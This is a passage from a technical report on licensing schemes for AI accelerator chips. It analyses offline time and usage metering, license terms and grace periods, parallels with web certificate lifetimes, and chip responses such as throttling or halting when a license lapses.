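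But if the company has managed to give all 1,000 chips the same ID as chip A, every chip accepts the license. The signature is valid and the ID matches on each one. The license number is also acceptable, because each chip has its own counter and none has used number 13 yet. All 1,000 chips run for six days, so a license meant for one chip provides about 16 years of chip time.

With challenge-response, the copied file would fail on the other 999 chips even if their IDs were identical, because each chip requires a different nonce. To license all of them, the company would have to send the authority 1,000 requests in chip A's name. An authority that counted requests would sign one and investigate the rest.

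If the company could roll the 999 chips back to firmware from before the licensing scheme, they would run without a license file. If the company had stolen the authority's key, it wouldn't need to copy a license, because it could sign a valid one for each chip.

Even a flawless protocol controls only which messages a chip accepts, so an owner could keep the chip running without a license by physically altering the meter or the circuit that halts it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats protection against such tampering as an open research problem, and CHIPS Alliance does not require Caliptra to withstand attacks that open the chip's package.

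## Measuring time or use without a network

A license that lasts 30 days works only if the chip can measure 30 days. An ordinary computer gets the date from the internet. An isolated chip can rely only on its own circuits and the messages its owner passes on, and the owner may want the license to last longer than it should.

A thirty-day license could run for thirty calendar days, whether or not the chip has power, or for thirty days of powered-on time. The authority could instead grant an amount of work, measured in clock cycles or arithmetic operations.

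Suppose three chips receive licenses that would each last 30 days on a chip computing nonstop at 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second). The busy chip does that. The idle chip stays on but computes for only six hours a day and slows to 0.5 GHz for the other 18. The third chip is unpowered in a warehouse, and its owner hasn't loaded the license yet.

| What the license counts | Busy chip | Mostly idle chip | Chip in the warehouse |
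|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Powered-on time | 30 days | 30 days | No limit |
| Clock cycles | 30 days | 69 days | No limit |
| Arithmetic operations | 30 days | 120 days | No limit |

If the authority issues its last calendar licenses on September 1, every chip will have stopped by October 1. With any of the other measures, the owner could take the third chip out of the warehouse five years later and still get 30 days of computing from it.

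### A clock with its own battery

The obvious way to count calendar time is a real-time clock, a circuit that counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal and runs on a battery when the machine is off. A typical crystal runs fast or slow by about 20 parts per million, which is ten and a half minutes a year or 52 seconds over a 30-day license, so drift hardly matters.

An owner who tampers with the clock can gain much more. The crystal is a separate component, so someone with a soldering iron could replace it with a signal source running at half the normal frequency, and a 30-day license would last 60 days. Removing the battery is easier. If the clock then restarted from a default date, say January 1, 2026, an unused license that expired in March 2026 would become valid again. A chip that has lost the date therefore has to refuse all work until it gets a date it can verify. This rule also stops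 an honest owner's chip if its battery dies.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a clock that constantly corrects itself for temperature and pressure. If its sensors reported something abnormal, the chip could erase its own private keys. A battery inside a protective enclosure would keep the clock running through reboots, shipping and storage. With two layers of batteries, technicians could replace the outer layer, and the inner layer would trigger a response if the outer one were missing for too long. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for a compliance processor on AI chips, also includes a real-time clock with tamper detection. These are research ideas, and nobody appears to have tested such a clock on an accelerator.

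### Signed time from outside

A chip that can exchange messages could ask a trusted server for the date. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol in which the client sends a nonce and the server signs a reply that contains the time and depends on the nonce. The client can then verify that the server signed the reply after receiving the request. The IESG, which approves internet protocols, has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental protocol.

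The signature doesn't show how long the reply took to arrive. The chip's owner controls its network cable and could hold a reply dated September 1 until September 20. If the chip then set its clock to September 1, the clock would be 19 days behind. Network Time Security, an internet standard from the IETF, explains that cryptography can't prevent this, because a delay doesn't change the message.

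The usual defense is to reject slow replies. The IETF calculates that a delay can shift a client's clock by at most half the round trip. The standard limit on the round trip is one second, so the error can't exceed half a second. Roughtime clients also have a maximum delay. But a client needs its own timer to enforce the limit, and a one-second limit would exclude any site that depends on a courier.

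A licensed chip could instead handle delay by starting a timer when it generates the nonce and adding the entire wait to the time in the server's reply. The server must have signed the reply after the timer started, so the result can't be earlier than the true time. The owner would gain nothing by holding back the reply, and holding back the request would set the chip's clock ahead, which would shorten the license. This would work even if a courier carried the messages, as long as the chip stayed on and nobody slowed the timer.

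After the exchange, the chip depends on its own clock again. According to Ladd and Dansarie, if the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction φ, the error grows by at most *d* × φ over *d* seconds. For a 30-day license, that limit is 52 seconds with an untouched crystal, as before, and 15 days if the owner has halved the crystal's frequency.

Fresh timestamps would correct a slow clock, but the owner can decline to fetch them. The chip could refuse to run without a new timestamp every day, but each timestamp would then work as a one-day license. A less demanding precaution is to save the latest verified date in permanent memory and reject any license that expired before it, as the IETF recommends for security certificates. If the authority put a date in every license, each renewal would move the saved date forward. The owner could not turn the clock back past the last renewal, but could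 still slow it down afterward.

Satellites broadcast the time to places with no internet connection. The owner would have to install an antenna and run a cable to the chips, and so would control the signal they receive. Attackers can imitate ordinary GPS signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers two alternatives that may be harder to fake, the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo satellites and a service called Satellite Time and Location. However, an owner could record genuine signals and play them back a month later. The paper notes that defending against replays may require a secure clock near the chip, which would make the satellites largely unnecessary.

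### The clocks in security chips and enclaves

Many servers already contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which has a clock that doesn't track the date. According to the manual page for *tpm2_readclock*, a tpm2-tools command that reads the clock, it counts the milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since someone last cleared the TPM, so time spent unpowered in a warehouse doesn't count. The reading includes a flag called "safe", which shows whether the clock might be repeating values it has already passed. In the TPM code that Android publishes, the flag changes to "no" when the TPM restarts after losing power without an orderly shutdown.

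The same code lets software set the clock forward but not back. This suits licensing, since moving the clock forward can only shorten a license. But clearing the TPM restarts the count, and tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clockrateadjust* describes a command that slows or speeds up the clock to match real time better. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) notes that an attacker who owns the TPM can make its clock wrong by up to 32.5%. A clock running 32.5% slow would stretch a 30-day license to 44 days. Under a licensing scheme the owner is the possible attacker, so the manufacturer would have to prevent the owner from using these commands.

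Secure enclaves have a similar problem. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that the computer's own operating system can't read or alter, which lets customers run private software on someone else's machine. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that an enclave's source of time usually lies outside the protected area. A hostile operating system can pause the enclave, change the processor's time counter and then resume the enclave. The consequences the paper lists include getting around a credential's expiry, which is what someone trying to cheat a license would want to do.

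According to *SvTPM* (2019), an enclave on Intel's platform could use a protected real-time clock to measure the seconds elapsed since an earlier reading, even on a disconnected machine. Each reading came with a nonce, and the enclave could trust the elapsed time as long as the nonce had not changed. This is close to what an offline license needs, since a license that runs for 30 days from activation needs only elapsed time, not the date. The chip would still have to record the starting point where its owner couldn't change it.

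Another system, T3E, takes the time from a TPM. The operating system can delay the TPM's messages, so T3E limits how many times software may use one timestamp and halts the software at that limit. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the right limit is hard to choose because it depends on the program and the hardware. If the limit is too low, honest users' programs stall, and if it is too high, an attacker can delay messages without the software halting.

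*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes that enclaves on several machines keep time together. After an interruption, an enclave gets the time from the others, or from a remote server if none can answer. However, the enclaves adopt the fastest clock in the group, so one dishonest machine could move the clocks of honest ones arbitrarily far ahead. If licensed chips used such a system with clocks that couldn't be set back, one saboteur could make the licenses of a whole cluster expire early.

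Bettinger and colleagues designed TriHaRd to fix this. Its enclaves compare clocks but never adopt one another's time, and an enclave whose clock fails the comparison stops giving out timestamps. In tests, TriHaRd resisted the known attacks on Triad and kept drift within 15 parts per million, about as good as a quartz crystal. But it needs a remote time server and tolerates dishonest operators on fewer than half of the machines, while a smuggler controls every machine in the building and can unplug the network.

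Newer processors protect the time counters of whole virtual machines. Intel's TDX raises an error if the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, has shifted the counter, and AMD's SecureTSC keeps such changes from affecting other virtual machines. Time received over a network is still a weak point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, found that existing network protections for enclaves keep messages secret and unaltered but don't stop system software from delaying them. All this research is mainly about attackers who control the software, but the owner of a smuggled accelerator also controls the circuit board.

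### Counting use instead of time

Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, so it doesn't need a trusted date. Every AI chip can count cycles, and Petrie gives three other reasons for choosing them. Cycles are the closest substitute for hours of use, so it is simple to write rules around them. The scheme only has to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure. And AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, whose counts the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

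How long Petrie's sample license of 10^15 cycles lasts depends on the chip's speed:

- At 2 GHz, 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days.
- At 1.5 GHz, 10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) = about 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days.

The authority would grant about 5.2 × 10^15 clock cycles for 30 days of operation at 2 GHz. The same license would last 40 days at 1.5 GHz, but the chip would do no more work.

A meter has a major advantage over a real-time clock, because an owner can't get more computing from a license by slowing the chip. If the owner halves the frequency of a real-time clock, the license lasts twice as long and allows twice as much computing. With a meter, halving the chip's frequency also halves its speed, so the license allows the same amount of computing as before. This holds only if the meter counts the signal that drives the computing circuits. If the meter had its own oscillator,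 the owner could slow that oscillator without slowing the rest of the chip.

An attacker might instead interfere with the wires that carry the count. Petrie admits that this is hard to prevent and suggests taking several readings and comparing them. If the readings disagreed, the owner would have to lose something, such as the rest of the current allowance. Attackers might also find ways to use the chip without triggering the check of the meter against the allowance. Petrie would reduce this risk by tying that check to an operation that the chip performs often and is hard to disable.

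Cycles are a crude measure of work because a chip uses them up even while waiting for data. Kulp and colleagues listed several alternatives in their 2024 paper: calendar time, powered-on time, energy, data moved to and from memory, and multiply-accumulate operations, the multiply-and-add steps that make up most AI computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* links traffic between chips to training or running a model across many of them, counts of floating-point arithmetic to high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and counts of integer arithmetic to high-speed matrix multiplication.

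A narrow measure is easier to evade. If a license covered only floating-point operations, an owner could shift some of the work to integer operations. Using several meters would make this harder and help expose tampering. GPUs already count many of these quantities to help programmers find faults and improve performance, but users can reset the counters. A licensing scheme would need counters that reset only when the rules allow, for example at renewal.

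### What happens to the allowance at power-off

In both of Petrie's main designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If shutdowns happen at random moments, a 2 GHz chip with a license for 10^15 cycles loses almost three days of computing on average.

A saved balance, like a record of used licenses, isn't safe in ordinary flash memory. The owner could copy the memory, use up the balance and restore the copy, so the balance needs memory that only the chip can rewrite.

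A chip has too few one-time fuses to record use by the hour, which would take about 44,000 steps over five years. Flash memory in a protective enclosure has enough room, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip can't record every cycle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, in addition to the capacitor-powered save when the electricity fails. It also mentions rounding the count up at each startup. If a chip without a capacitor saved its count every hour and added an hour at each startup, an owner would gain nothing by cutting the power just before a save, and an honest owner would lose at most an hour per restart.

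Erasing a chip's metered allowance when it loses power can help the authority deter theft. A chip stolen on September 12 with a calendar license for September can run until the end of the month. If thieves unplug a chip with a metered allowance, they erase the allowance, and the chip won't run again unless they also stole unused licenses for it. Preserving the allowance through a power cut would help lawful owners, but it would also let thieves use whatever remained.

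### Which measure suits which purpose

A cycle meter is probably enough against smuggling. Someone who pays black-market prices for an accelerator wants to run it hard, so the allowance runs out about as quickly as a calendar license would. The chip doesn't need a battery or a trusted date. A meter also suits a data center that a host state might seize, because it limits how much work the new occupants can get from the chips. If they cut the power to move the chips, they lose the remaining allowance.

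Operation counts suit rules based on how much computing someone does. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cycle counts can't measure that directly, because some chips do far more work per cycle than others.

An emergency pause is the strongest case for tracking calendar time, because the authority would want to know when the last chip will stop. Owners who expected a pause could stockpile metered licenses. A year's supply for one chip at 2 GHz is about 63 of Petrie's sample licenses, and they would still work ten years later. If the chip had a real-time clock, each license could set a deadline for activation, and the chip would count cycles after activation. An owner who slowed the clock could activate old licenses late but would not get extra cycles from them.

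With challenge-response, the authority can use its own calendar instead. It could sign one week's worth of cycles for each chip every week, and the chip would need only a meter. The chip should hold no more than a week's allowance, or an owner could build up a reserve by leaving it on but idle. An owner might still stretch the last week's allowance over months by keeping the chip powered on and nearly idle. The authority wouldn't know when that chip would stop, only that it had at most a week of full-speed computing left.

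## Choosing the license term and grace period

The cloud company in the earlier example renews its month-long licenses on the first of every month and has a three-day grace period. If the authority's servers fail on the night of September 30 and stay down for four days, all of the company's chips halt, even though none were stolen. A longer term would prevent this, but it would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

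### Why fast revocation and outage tolerance conflict

Let the term be *T* days and the grace period *G* days, and suppose that the chip renews its license every *R* days, where *R* is less than *T*. Each new license replaces the old one and runs for *T* days from the renewal. Right after a renewal, the chip can run for *T* + *G* days without another license. By the time the next renewal is due, it has *T* − *R* + *G* days left. Two formulas follow:

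- **Outage tolerance:** A lawful user's chips survive any renewal outage shorter than *T* − *R* + *G* days. The worst case is an outage that begins just before a renewal is due.
- **Residual operating time:** After the authority decides to refuse renewal, a chip runs for between *T* − *R* + *G* and *T* + *G* more days. If the decision is equally likely to fall at any point between renewals, the average is *T* − *R*/2 + *G*.

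With a 30-day term, a renewal every 20 days and a seven-day grace period, lawful users have 17 days (30 − 20 + 7) to complete a delayed renewal before their chips stop working. After a decision to refuse renewal, a chip keeps running for 17 to 37 days, depending on when it last renewed, or 27 days on average.

The outage tolerance equals the shortest residual operating time because an isolated chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage. If an honest user's chip can run for 17 days without a renewal, so can a thief's. Sending a signed refusal that stops the chip at once wouldn't remove this limit, because the thief could block the signal. The authority therefore can't guarantee revocation faster than the longest outage it wants honest users' chips to run through.

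Renewing more often narrows the range of residual operating times but doesn't remove this limit:

| Term | Renewal every | Grace period | Outage tolerance | Residual operating time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3–33 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 7 days | 17 days | 17–37 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 7 days | 36 days | 36–37 days |
| 11 days | 1 day | 7 days | 17 days | 17–18 days |

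The first row is the cloud company's schedule, which leaves only the grace period as protection against an outage. In the third row, daily renewal more than doubles the outage tolerance of the second row, but a chip that is refused renewal can still run for 37 days. In the last row, the authority combines daily renewal with a shorter term. Honest users keep the second row's 17-day outage tolerance, and the longest residual operating time falls from 37 days to 18.

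The formulas depend only on the sum of the term and the grace period, so a 37-day term with no grace period would give the same results as a 30-day term with a seven-day grace period. But with the grace period, the chip can warn its operator when the term ends, leaving a week to fix the problem.

A badly designed grace period could also make licensing useless. Suppose a chip allowed seven days' grace whenever it had no valid license, but lost its record of that grace when powered off. Its owner could run it indefinitely by restarting it once a week. To prevent this, the chip should either start the grace period only when a valid license expires and end it at any restart, or keep a permanent record of the grace it has used.

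### Saved-up licenses

The analysis so far assumes that the chip holds one license at a time. If licenses can be stored and count use instead of calendar time, an owner can save some for later. Petrie expects that some owners would do this so they could keep running if approvals stopped. Saving *S* days' worth of licenses adds *S* days to both the outage tolerance and the residual operating time. Two spare 30-day licenses would raise the residual operating time in the main example from 17–37 days to 77–97 days.

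Owners can build up a reserve without meaning to. A chip that works half the time but receives 30 days of metered use every month accumulates 15 unused days a month, or half a year's use in a year. Early renewal has a similar effect if the chip adds each new allowance to what is left. A chip that runs constantly and receives a 30-day allowance every 20 days gains 10 days each time. After 18 renewals, which take about a year, it holds 210 days of use. A license should therefore fill the meter up to a fixed maximum instead of adding a full allowance each time.

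If owners can store licenses, the signed usage reports that Petrie suggests would limit how many they hold in reserve. The chip records a license as used when it starts running on that license, so the authority can send the next one while the current one is running, and the owner never has more than one in reserve. With Petrie's 5.8-day sample license, a chip that ran constantly would survive an outage of at least 5.8 days and would stop within 11.6 days of a refusal. Petrie ranks these reports below secure boot and secure memory in importance. That ranking seems too low for a scheme meant to halt chips in an emergency, because without the reports the authority wouldn't know how long the halt would take.

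Owners can't save up challenge-response licenses, but the allowance inside the chip can still build up, so the meter needs a maximum there too.

### How fuses limit the term

On existing chips, the number of spare fuses limits how short the term of a stored license can be. With 100 spare bits and a five-year life, the average term must be at least about 18 days if each license burns one fuse, or 55 days if each burns three. If a chip holds one running license and one in reserve, then at these minimum terms it would keep running after being refused a new license for 18 to 37 days with one fuse per license, and for up to 111 days with three.

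Restarts burn fuses too, so a chip that restarts every two weeks would use up 100 bits in less than four years, however long its licenses lasted. To save fuses, Petrie proposes issuing larger licenses less often, but this slows revocation.

The main version of Petrie's 2025 hardware design has no such limit, but the backup blocks that rely on stored secret bits instead of cryptography have a different one. Each of these blocks shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each nonce picks out 50 of them, which a valid license must contain, so every license reveals up to 50 secret bits to anyone who keeps a copy.

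Petrie proposes monthly licenses for these blocks and allows for about 100 over five years, including some for restarts. An attacker who had kept them all would know at most half of the secret after five years. The attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new license, which would take roughly 2^25 (34 million) attempts, or about a year at one second per attempt. Daily licenses would expose the secret much sooner, since 200 of them could reveal all 10,000 bits. A chip could combine these monthly blocks with ordinary blocks that need daily licenses, and it would stop working properly when its daily licenses ran out.

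### Terms that authors have proposed

The terms in Petrie's two papers range from half a day to a month, with the 2024 sample license in between. In the 2025 paper, Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day in one calculation, but recommends a validity of "days" when discussing network failures, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices. These figures are compatible if the chip renews much more often than it has to. A three-day license renewed twice a day would let a chip run for two and a half days without contact, and would stop it within three days if renewal were refused.

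Most other proposals leave the license term open. CNAS describes a "periodically renewed" key, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "periodic authorization". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a fixed amount of computing or clock time but doesn't specify how much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says renewals would normally be automatic. Short terms would require this in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the size of a license as an open research question.

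### Web certificates as a parallel

The best-studied system of short-lived permissions is the one that secures websites. A certificate authority issues each site a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Each certificate has an expiry date, and browsers warn visitors away from sites whose certificates have expired. If someone steals a site's private key before the certificate expires, the authority can revoke the certificate by adding it to a published revocation list or by reporting the revocation when a browser queries its status.

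Revocation has worked badly. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, says in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that the services that report revocations have trouble handling the volume of requests. Browsers must wait for third-party servers to answer, and some give up. Certificate authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules set a clear deadline. By contrast, the ballot calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable". A browser can enforce one without contacting anybody.

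The ballot, which Apple proposed, cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted for it and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favor. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule: 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

Besides citing the failures of revocation, the ballot argues that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, so it becomes less trustworthy with age. Short lifetimes, it argues, also limit the damage from certificates issued by mistake, make weak cryptography easier to replace and encourage operators to automate renewal. Most of this applies to chips too. An operating license reflects what the authority knew about the chip's owner when it signed the license, and the authority may need to change its signing key.

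Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, has gone further by offering, since January 2026, certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. These rely on expiry instead of revocation. *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* (Aas, 2025) explains that they don't include the addresses browsers use to look up revocations. The digital rights group EFF, which develops the renewal program Certbot, says that lifetimes of 10 days or less make revocation unnecessary.

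The formulas for chips also work for certificates, with no grace period:

| Certificate | Lifetime | Renewal after | Outage tolerance | Validity left after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt default in 2026 | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30–90 days |
| Let's Encrypt default from February 2028 | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days | 15–45 days |
| Industry maximum from March 2029, renewed monthly | 47 days | 31 days | 16 days | 16–47 days |
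| Let's Encrypt six-day option, renewed by Certbot | 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 80–160 hours |

The industry chose 47 days with a similar calculation in mind. DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, breaks the number down into a 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day. An operator who renews monthly therefore has 16 days to fix a failed renewal.

ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which for a 30-day chip license means every 20 days. Under this rule, without a grace period, a certificate or chip can keep working after the decision to refuse renewal for up to three times the outage tolerance. Certbot renews six-day certificates halfway through, which reduces the ratio to two. ISRG also warns operators whose software always renews after 60 days. With 45-day certificates,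 their sites would have no valid certificate for 15 days of every 60-day cycle. A chip with a 45-day license on that schedule would be halted for the same 15 days, minus any grace period.

Shorter terms mean more work for the authority. In *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, Hoffman-Andrews (2026) expects the move from 90-day to 45-day certificates to double Let's Encrypt's daily renewals. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days when it started in 2015 so that operators who hadn't automated renewal could still do it by hand (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Six-day certificates remain optional because not every operator is ready for them (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). A licensing scheme would probably also need to start with long terms and shorten them as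 operators automated renewal.

Short terms also do little good if the authority relies on old evidence. The ballot therefore reduces how long a certificate authority may reuse its check that the applicant controls a website, from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own limit from 30 days to seven hours. An authority that renewed chip licenses every week based on an annual inspection could keep renewing a smuggled chip's license for months.

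### Where the parallel fails

The most important difference between web certificates and chip licenses is who enforces the expiry date. The visitor's browser enforces a certificate's expiry. The visitor wants protection from fake sites, and the site's operator can't change the browser's clock. A chip has to enforce the license against its own owner, and the owner of a smuggled chip can tamper with its clock, its meter or the circuit that halts it, so the "incredibly reliable" expiry of web certificates doesn't carry over.

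Expiry also disrupts a chip more than a website. An expired certificate can make a website unreachable, but the server behind it keeps working, and its operator can get a certificate from another issuer, such as Google Trust Services, which also offers short-lived certificates according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. A halted chip does no work, and under most proposals it can get a new license from only one authority, or a group of regulators that must sign together. A chip therefore needs to tolerate longer outages than a website does, even if their issuers are equally reliable.

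Public web servers are almost always online, so software can renew their certificates every few days. Some AI data centers are deliberately kept offline and may need a courier to deliver each license renewal. Six-day web certificates are good evidence that frequent automatic renewal is practical for connected chips, but not that a six-day term would suit every data center.

### Different terms for different risks

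An authority doesn't have to choose one term for all chips. CNAS wanted to start with exports to places where diversion was likely, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise proposes licensing for countries with a heightened risk of theft or re-export. The same reasoning supports shorter terms in those places. For example, an authority might choose:

| Site | Term | Renewal every | Grace period | Outage tolerance | Residual operating time |
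|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected site with a high risk of diversion | 7 days | 1 day | None | 6 days | 6–7 days |
| Trusted domestic data center | 60 days | 20 days | 14 days | 54 days | 54–74 days |

The trusted data center could keep running for almost eight weeks without contact with the authority. The riskier site would have to restore contact within six days, but a chip stolen from it would stop working within a week of the authority refusing to renew its license.

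With stored licenses, the authority can set these terms by writing a different allowance into each license. Petrie's security blocks add a fixed amount for every license, so the authority would instead vary how many licenses it signed in a row. If each license covered a day's work, the authority could sign seven for the riskier site and 60 for the trusted one. The meter's maximum would then have to be at least 60 days.

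Long license terms at trusted sites would give smugglers a reason to obtain chips from those sites. If a chip with a calendar license were stolen from the domestic data center, it could run for 74 days after the authority refused renewal.

The authority also can't shorten terms at short notice. If it moved the domestic data center to seven-day terms during a crisis, the 60-day licenses it had already signed would remain valid. A chip that had renewed the day before could keep running without renewing again for more than ten weeks.

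## What a chip does when its license lapses

The stolen chip in the opening example halts completely when its license lapses, as it would under the CNAS proposal and in both of Petrie's main designs. The RAND scheme would instead slow it to 1% of its computing performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls any such response a "throttling action". It can reduce or remove one function of the chip, such as memory transfers, or all of them.

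### The range of responses

The possible responses run from mild to destructive, and Nvidia already restricts unlicensed virtual GPUs in stages:

- Warning only: the chip reports the lapse and keeps working. Lawful users lose nothing, and neither do smugglers.
- Slower clock: the chip runs at, say, 10% of its normal frequency. Lawful users and smugglers alike keep a tenth of their computing power.
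- Reduced bandwidth: the chip exchanges data more slowly with its own memory or with other chips. Slow memory holds back almost all AI work for everyone. Slow links between chips spare small lawful users, but they also spare a smuggler whose work fits on a few chips.
- Cap on linked chips: the chip works at full speed, but only in a small group. A small lawful user keeps everything, while a smuggler keeps many small groups but no large cluster.
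- Refusal of new jobs: the chip finishes its current work and accepts no more. Lawful users and smugglers both keep whatever they had already started.
- Complete halt: the chip computes nothing until it receives a valid license. A lawful user has a machine that can restart later, and a smuggler has one to break into or sell for parts.
- Permanent disablement: the chip destroys something it needs in order to start, for example by blowing internal fuses. Both are left with scrap.

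Permanent disablement is a poor response to a lapse, because a four-day outage at the license authority could destroy every chip an honest company owned. Its advantage is that halted chips in a smuggler's warehouse would stay disabled even if someone later stole the signing key. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want ordinary enforcement to be nondestructive. They reserve permanent disablement for physical tampering, and even then they want false alarms to be rare.

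### Three cases

Suppose a hospital has one server with eight chips that runs a model for reading scans. A licensed AI company is 10 days into a 100-day training run on 10,000 chips, and a smuggler has a cluster of the same size. All their licenses lapse, but the hospital's and the company's lapse by mistake.

| Response | Hospital server | Licensed training run | Smuggled cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
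| Warning only | Full service | Full speed | Full use |
| Clock at 10% | A 3-second answer takes 30 seconds | The last 90 days take 900 | The work of 1,000 chips |
| Slow links between servers | Full service | Slows sharply | Large training slows sharply, but small jobs don't |
| At most eight linked chips | Full service | Stops | 1,250 separate groups of eight |
| No new jobs | Finishes the current scan | Finishes the run | Finishes current work |
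| Complete halt | No service | Stops until renewal | Nothing |
| Permanent disablement | Needs a new server | Needs 10,000 new chips | Nothing |

Refusing new jobs is harder than it looks in the table, because a chip receives a stream of small operations and has no obvious way to detect where a job ends. The hospital's program might start once and then read scans for months. If the whole program counts as one job, a smuggler could start a similar program before the lapse and keep sending it work. To prevent this, the chip would need a limit on how much work it could do after the lapse, which is in effect a short extra license.

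The table also covers only the case where all the chips lapse together. Chips in a training run usually wait for one another after each round of computing, so a single chip running at 10% speed can slow down the other 9,999. A halted chip may do less harm, because the operator's software can detect the failure and switch to a spare.

### Why a slower clock favors large owners

A uniform slowdown cuts every owner's computing power by the same proportion, so whoever has the most chips still has the most computing power. At 10% speed, a smuggler's 10,000 chips do the work of 1,000 full-speed chips, while a hospital's eight chips do less than the work of one.

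A lower speed doesn't solve this. To cut the smuggler to the equivalent of eight full-speed chips, the authority would have to slow every chip to 0.08% of normal speed. The hospital's 3-second answer would then take more than an hour.

Under the RAND scheme, a chip whose license has lapsed can do 1% of its normal work, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 100. The smuggler would have to house and power all 10,000, so for most commercial purposes the limit is close to a shutdown. The remaining 1% matters more to a country with a very large stock. If the 450,000 or more chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 and 2025 had been subject to the scheme, they could still do the work of about 4,500 after their licenses lapsed.

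### What a bandwidth limit does

Slowing the links between chips is more selective. Ansari describes a proposal, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, to keep traffic between a chip and any others outside its approved group, or pod, below 1 gigabyte per second. The same limit could take effect when a chip's license lapsed.

Suppose each chip in a training run computes for 10 seconds and then sends 20 GB of updates to chips outside its pod. At 50 GB per second, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds. With a limit of 1 GB per second, it takes 20 seconds, so each round lasts 30 seconds instead of 10.4, and the run slows to about a third of its normal speed. A limit of 0.1 GB per second would slow it to 5% of normal speed. The hospital's eight chips exchange data only with one another, so neither limit affects them as long as the whole server counts as one pod.

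However, the smuggler can have the chips exchange updates less often. If they did so once every 100 rounds, the 1 GB limit would add only 20 seconds to every 1,000 seconds of computing, a loss of 2%, though the model might learn less from each round. Developers are getting better at this kind of training. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on chips spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without hurting other scientific computing, and rates limits built into chips as "speculative".

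There are physical ways around a limit too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that data could travel through a server's main processor instead of the direct links between chips, though more slowly. An attacker might also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups meant to be separate, which would take much less effort than breaking the license check on all 10,000.

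Bandwidth limits would not slow a smuggler who wants to run existing models instead of training new ones, because each of the 1,250 groups of eight chips could run its own copy of a model at full speed. The limits therefore suit rules about large-scale training better than rules about who may own a chip. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly suggests fixed groups of chips and bandwidth limits to prevent unauthorized training, and offline licensing to enforce restrictions on users and locations.

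### A guaranteed minimum

The most developed idea for a degraded mode comes from work on a separate compliance processor that would monitor an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* defines a "baseline ruleset" as a simple, fairly restrictive set of rules that a device falls back on when its operating license or full rules expire.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that such rules could always allow two kinds of computation. The first is anything run on a small enough cluster with a slow enough outside connection. They would set the size limit to match what malicious users could probably get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. The second is work that particular authorities have approved at some point, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. The authorities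 could not later withdraw their approval.

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline, the ordinary work a chip can still do after its license lapses, to a bill of rights. Their main worry is political deadlock. In their scheme, several major states must sign each update to the rules, and the old rules expire after, say, three months. Without a baseline, every device would lock down if the states couldn't agree. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock could even refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. A baseline would let chips everywhere keep doing ordinary work. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting one state, or a majority, extend the old rules.

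The hospital would keep its service under either permission, and the large training run would stop. But a limit on cluster size doesn't limit the number of clusters, so the smuggler could still run 1,250 small ones. Aarne and Petrie admit that a baseline would be "technically very challenging" to build into early versions. The processor would have to reliably measure the size of its cluster, or identify an approved model, even while the owner was trying to falsify the result.

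### Stopping without losing work

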